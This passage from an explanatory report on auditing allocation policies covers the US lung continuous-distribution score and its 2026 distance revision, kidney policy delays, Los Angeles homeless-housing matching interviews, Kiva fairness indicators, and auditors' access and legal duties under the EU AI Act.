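The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes US allocation policy, consulted several of these standards when it redesigned its lung policy. The old rules sorted candidates into 36 ordered classes by age, blood type and distance from the donor hospital. Medical priority mattered only within a class. One boundary lay at 250 nautical miles, so a candidate 251 nautical miles away with a medical priority score of 90 out of 100 came after one 200 nautical miles away with a score of 50.

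The network wanted to replace the classes with *continuous distribution*, in which each candidate receives a single score for each organ offer. It began by inferring the values in the old rules. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, used the same type of ranking model as the PROGRESA study. They fitted it to 6,466 lists of candidates for adult donors' lungs from 2018 and obtained

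score = 0.040 × medical priority − 0.007 × distance − 1.601 if under 12 ± 1.008 for blood type

The last term is positive if the candidate's blood type is identical to the donor's and negative if it is only compatible. In this formula, being 143 nautical miles closer counted as much as 25 extra points of medical priority.

The network's comparison of old and new values gives distance 81% of the total weight under the old rules. That figure is based on the largest difference each trait could make. The farthest candidate was 4,415 miles away, so distance accounts for 30.9 of the 38.4 points for all traits combined. If we count only distances up to 1,000 miles, its share falls to about 48%. Alcorn (2020) acknowledges in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* that the 81% depends on distances that may be infeasible.

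The network then asked 196 people what the weights should be. Using the *analytic hierarchy process*, they compared the criteria in pairs on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important), and software turned their answers into weights. With only two criteria, someone who rated urgency three times as important as distance would give them weights of 75% and 25%. About 44% of participants were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients, a category that included recipients' families. Participants took eight minutes on average.

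Hospital professionals were the only group to rank medical urgency first. Staff of the organisations that recover organs put previous living donors first, while every other group put them last or second to last. When comparing only survival without a transplant and survival after one, the general public gave them weights of 36% and 64%, almost the reverse of the old score, which gave survival without a transplant twice the weight.

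The table compares the weights from the old rules, the exercise and the lung committee with those in the score that took effect in 2023 and its 2026 revision. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* describes the revision. The community column counts six groups of participants equally.

| Criterion | Old rules, inferred | Community, 2020 | Committee, 2020 | Score from 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
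|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival without a transplant) | 7% | 18% | 27% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after a transplant | 3% | 19% | 10% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Difficulty of finding a match | 5% | 18% | 19% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Age | 4% | 22% | 26% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Previous living donor | – | 11% | 9% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Distance and efficiency | 81% | 10% | 9% | 10% | 15% |

Some rows measure different things in the old and later figures. Under the old rules, the age weight for adult donors' lungs favoured adults over children, while the later weights favour children. The old figure for matching covers only blood type, but the later ones also cover height and antibodies. Alcorn's report gives 10% for the committee's weight on matching, but its other figures, including a 54% total for equity, imply 19%.

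Counting the six groups equally stops hospital professionals from dominating, but it can give a few people a lot of influence. The network repeated the exercise for kidneys in 2022 (Larkin, 2022, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*). Of the 431 participants, 65% were hospital professionals, 10% were patients and about 1% were members of the general public. Those members of the public, perhaps four people, counted for a sixth of the equally weighted result. Both reports warn the committees that the exercise is not a public opinion survey.

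The weights people state also depend on the range they have in mind, as the inferred 81% did. A few days into the kidney exercise, organisers changed the description of "a very nearby candidate" to make clear that the alternative was someone a very long flight away. Without that detail, two participants who agreed on how much each mile should matter could still have given different answers.

### More weight on distance, and a pause for kidneys

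In October 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, reported that more lungs were going to patients out of the official order. The increase correlated with the introduction of the 2023 score. The board asked the lung committee for changes to reduce the practice. According to a committee summary quoted by the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, the committee voted unanimously not to change the points.

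Three days later, the committee told the board that it was uncomfortable with any change, partly because the problem was already shrinking. It voted 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, that if the board insisted on acting, the most responsible option was to raise the weight on placement efficiency to 15% and adopt a new distance scale. The board voted 30 to 2 for an emergency increase to 15% (OPTN, 2025). The committee's modelling had linked weights above 15% to more deaths on the waiting list. At 15%, the new scale avoided most of the harm to children and patients with blood type O, but short patients remained particularly exposed to harm.

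The change cut every other weight by the same proportion, so the medical criteria kept their weights relative to one another but lost weight relative to distance. In the 2023 score, the full range of points for efficiency was 40% as large as the range for urgency. It is now about 64% as large. The scale that converts miles into points also changed, so an auditor who compared only the weights would miss part of the change. Staff at UNOS, the non-profit that ran the network at the time of the redesign, had wanted a model that separated clinical decisions from ethical ones, but a steeper scale for distance can move a patient down the list just as a larger weight can.

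The new score took effect on 7 May 2026, before the public could comment on it. The comment period ran until 3 July, and the emergency change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts or replaces it. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) argued that the original problem had largely resolved itself and that the change would increase deaths among patients who are hardest to match. Directors of lung programmes in California and Washington also asked the network to suspend the change.

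Not every specialist agreed. Neeraj Sinha, commenting on HRSA's page, first stressed the harm to equity but changed position within two weeks. Sinha then argued that giving distance more weight could weaken the incentive to keep patients listed until they are extremely ill, and might increase total survival even if more people died on the waiting list in the short term. Much of this dispute is about the policy's effects, and better evidence could settle that part.

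Kidney allocation does not yet use a continuous score. According to OPTN (2023), the kidney committee had spent years working on one, and by October 2023 it was fine-tuning the weights with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), using simulations to check travel distances and access for children and hard-to-match patients. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) write in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* that the analytical tools for this kind of work had advanced little since computer simulation was introduced in 1995.

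HRSA then halted all new work on continuous distribution from 1 July 2025, until the network had dealt with out-of-order allocation. In minutes published by OPTN (2025), one committee member expressed disappointment and said both tasks could continue at once. The committee has since turned to smaller projects, such as patient education and updated measures of kidney quality. In March 2026, the working group on out-of-order allocation was still moving from assessment to planning, and its recommendations were due in April (OPTN, 2026). An auditor of kidney allocation therefore has to examine the older rules and should not treat the 2022 weights as the policy's values.

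### Policymakers in Los Angeles and staff at Kiva

Interviews can uncover disagreements that average weights hide. Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025), in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, interviewed 13 people who influence how Los Angeles matches homeless people to housing. Most advised the local homelessness authority, and the others represented leading service providers. Two of the 13 had been homeless.

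The researchers showed them a system that places each client in a queue for one type of help. On past data, it raised the number of people leaving homelessness by about 300, or 2%. One version gave racial groups permanent supportive housing at equal rates (*allocation parity*), and the other equalized their rates of leaving homelessness (*outcome parity*).

A policy can rarely do both, as a simple case shows. Suppose two groups each have 100 clients. Without a housing unit, 20% of each group would leave homelessness. A unit raises a client's chance to 80% in the first group and 50% in the second. There are 60 units to allocate.

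| Rule | Units for each group | People leaving homelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation parity | 30 and 30 | 38 and 29 |
| Outcome parity | 20 and 40 | 32 and 32 |
| Most exits | 60 and 0 | 56 and 20 |

The policymakers disagreed about which kind of parity to aim for. One preferred equal allocation because the data might reflect past decisions about whom to help. Another objected that not everyone needs permanent supportive housing. This conflict arises in practice in Los Angeles, where a committee found that Black clients received this housing at rates at least as high as other groups but returned to homelessness much more often.

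The interviewees also disagreed about whether clients should know their place in the queue. Some understood why a client would want to know, but worried that a wrong estimate would break trust, or that someone facing a ten-year wait would stop engaging with services. They agreed more widely that people should stay involved in the decisions. Several also wanted software for the simpler task of finding out which housing a client is eligible for and which forms are missing.

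Their accounts of the records give reason to doubt values inferred from past decisions. They suspected that some clients and case managers exaggerated answers to raise vulnerability scores. One said that staff had to house a particular client if a politician called, whatever the client's score. An auditor working only from the data might attribute such a placement to the client's age or health.

For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) worked with Kiva, a non-profit through which individuals lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Kiva's recommendations affect which borrowers lenders see, and so who gets funded. Nine employees from five departments took part in three workshops between December 2024 and June 2025.

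The participants asked for more than equal funding rates. Some of their concerns were about how Kiva presents borrowers, since a clear photograph of a smiling face may attract more money than an equally good application without one. Others were about procedure. One participant suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as a farmers' market might rotate its stalls. Another worried about "playing God" by telling lenders what is fair, and preferred to give them filters and let them choose. Personalised recommendations raised a similar conflict, because they may bring lenders back, and so fund more loans overall, but may also hide some kinds of borrower.

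The researchers turned these concerns into indicators that Kiva could track, including photo characteristics, the share of users who search for themselves, the time left to fund a loan, and lenders' risk compared with the effect on borrowers. Participants in each workshop chose three key indicators but could not combine them into one verdict or predict how improving one would affect the others.

No borrowers or lenders took part. The researchers cite privacy, language and logistics as the reasons, and relied on employees to speak for the groups they work with. The indicators are therefore good evidence of what Kiva's staff consider fair, but an auditor should not present them as the views of borrowers.

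### What each kind of access permits

An auditor's access limits which standards they can apply. Documents may be enough to compare a policy with its stated aim, but checking whether it treats two similar people alike usually requires seeing its decisions or running test cases.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Read the aim, target variable, objective, constraints and any published weights | Whether the system in use follows them |
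| Past decisions | Describe patterns, and infer welfare weights if estimates of benefit exist | Needs and pressures that nobody recorded, and choices that never arose |
| Right to query | Pose chosen cases, change one trait at a time and repeat the test | Where the preferences came from |
| Right to retrain | Change the objective and the data separately | The influence of anything that all the versions share |

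How much access an auditor needs depends on the system. The lung score's weights and scales are public, so anyone with a candidate's details can work out how a change would affect that candidate. Documents reveal much less about a language model, so it is far more important that the auditor be allowed to query it.

### Auditing frameworks and legal duties

Published frameworks mostly specify a process. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit as a structured check of whether behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. It distinguishes examining the reasons for decisions, reviewing the code and measuring effects, and recommends repeating the audit as the system changes. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out five stages for a company's internal audit: scoping,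 mapping the people involved, collecting documents, testing, and reflecting on the results. Neither framework determines how much priority the worst off should have, so an organisation could complete every stage and still have chosen a standard that suits itself.

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, including health care. Article 27 requires a public body to assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The body must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, who may be affected, the likely harms, the human oversight, and what it will do if the harms occur. It reports the results to a national regulator, and the public can see a summary in an EU database. People can request an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that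 significantly affect them.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. An auditor should check the start date in the current text before calling a missing assessment a breach. The Act may not apply to a points formula written entirely by people, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules set by humans.

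Article 27 does not require a public body to publish its welfare weights or its estimates of who benefits. Regulators can obtain documentation and training data, and can obtain source code under stricter conditions. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for documentation and, if it is not enough, request technical tests. An independent auditor has no general right to this material or testing and usually needs a contract or the institution's consent. Canada requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment before using an automated decision system, and UK government policy requires central departments to publish records of significant algorithmic tools. These records help an auditor find a system and its stated purpose, but may not show whom it favours.

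### What to put in the report

A report should first state what the auditor assumed about benefit, because different assumptions can reverse the result. For the lung score, one such assumption is the length of time over which survival counts. The current score uses one year for survival on the waiting list and five years for survival after a transplant. Sinha suggested shortening the post-transplant period to three or four years to improve access for older patients. Critics of the UK liver score, however, think its five-year limit favours older patients. The two schemes use the limit differently, so an auditor cannot assume that a conclusion about one applies to the other.

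The report should also describe other theories that fit the decisions about as well, and give a case where their predictions differ. Stewart and colleagues' formula reproduced the old lung rankings closely, with a rank correlation above 90%. But it gives 2.85 points to the candidate with a priority of 90 and 1.61 to the one with 50, while the real rules ranked the second candidate first. An auditor who had only the rankings might have concluded that the network traded distance against urgency at a steady rate, when no amount of urgency could move a patient across a boundary.

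Margins of error are necessary but can be misleadingly small. With 2.6 million ranked entries, the standard error on the distance coefficient was below 0.001, but the reported importance of distance fell from 81% to 48% when we changed the range of distances. An auditor should therefore recalculate the main result under each reasonable assumption and report the full range of results.

If the report recommends a change, it should say who would gain and who would lose, in numbers of people where possible. Averages are not enough for this. For example, the 2026 lung score should shorten the typical journey, but we can't infer from that how it would affect a short patient who lives far from most donors. A useful report would compare transplant rates and waiting-list deaths before and after the change by height, blood type, age and region, and would name any group too small for a reliable estimate.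 It should also say which of these groups the auditor consulted and who represented the others.
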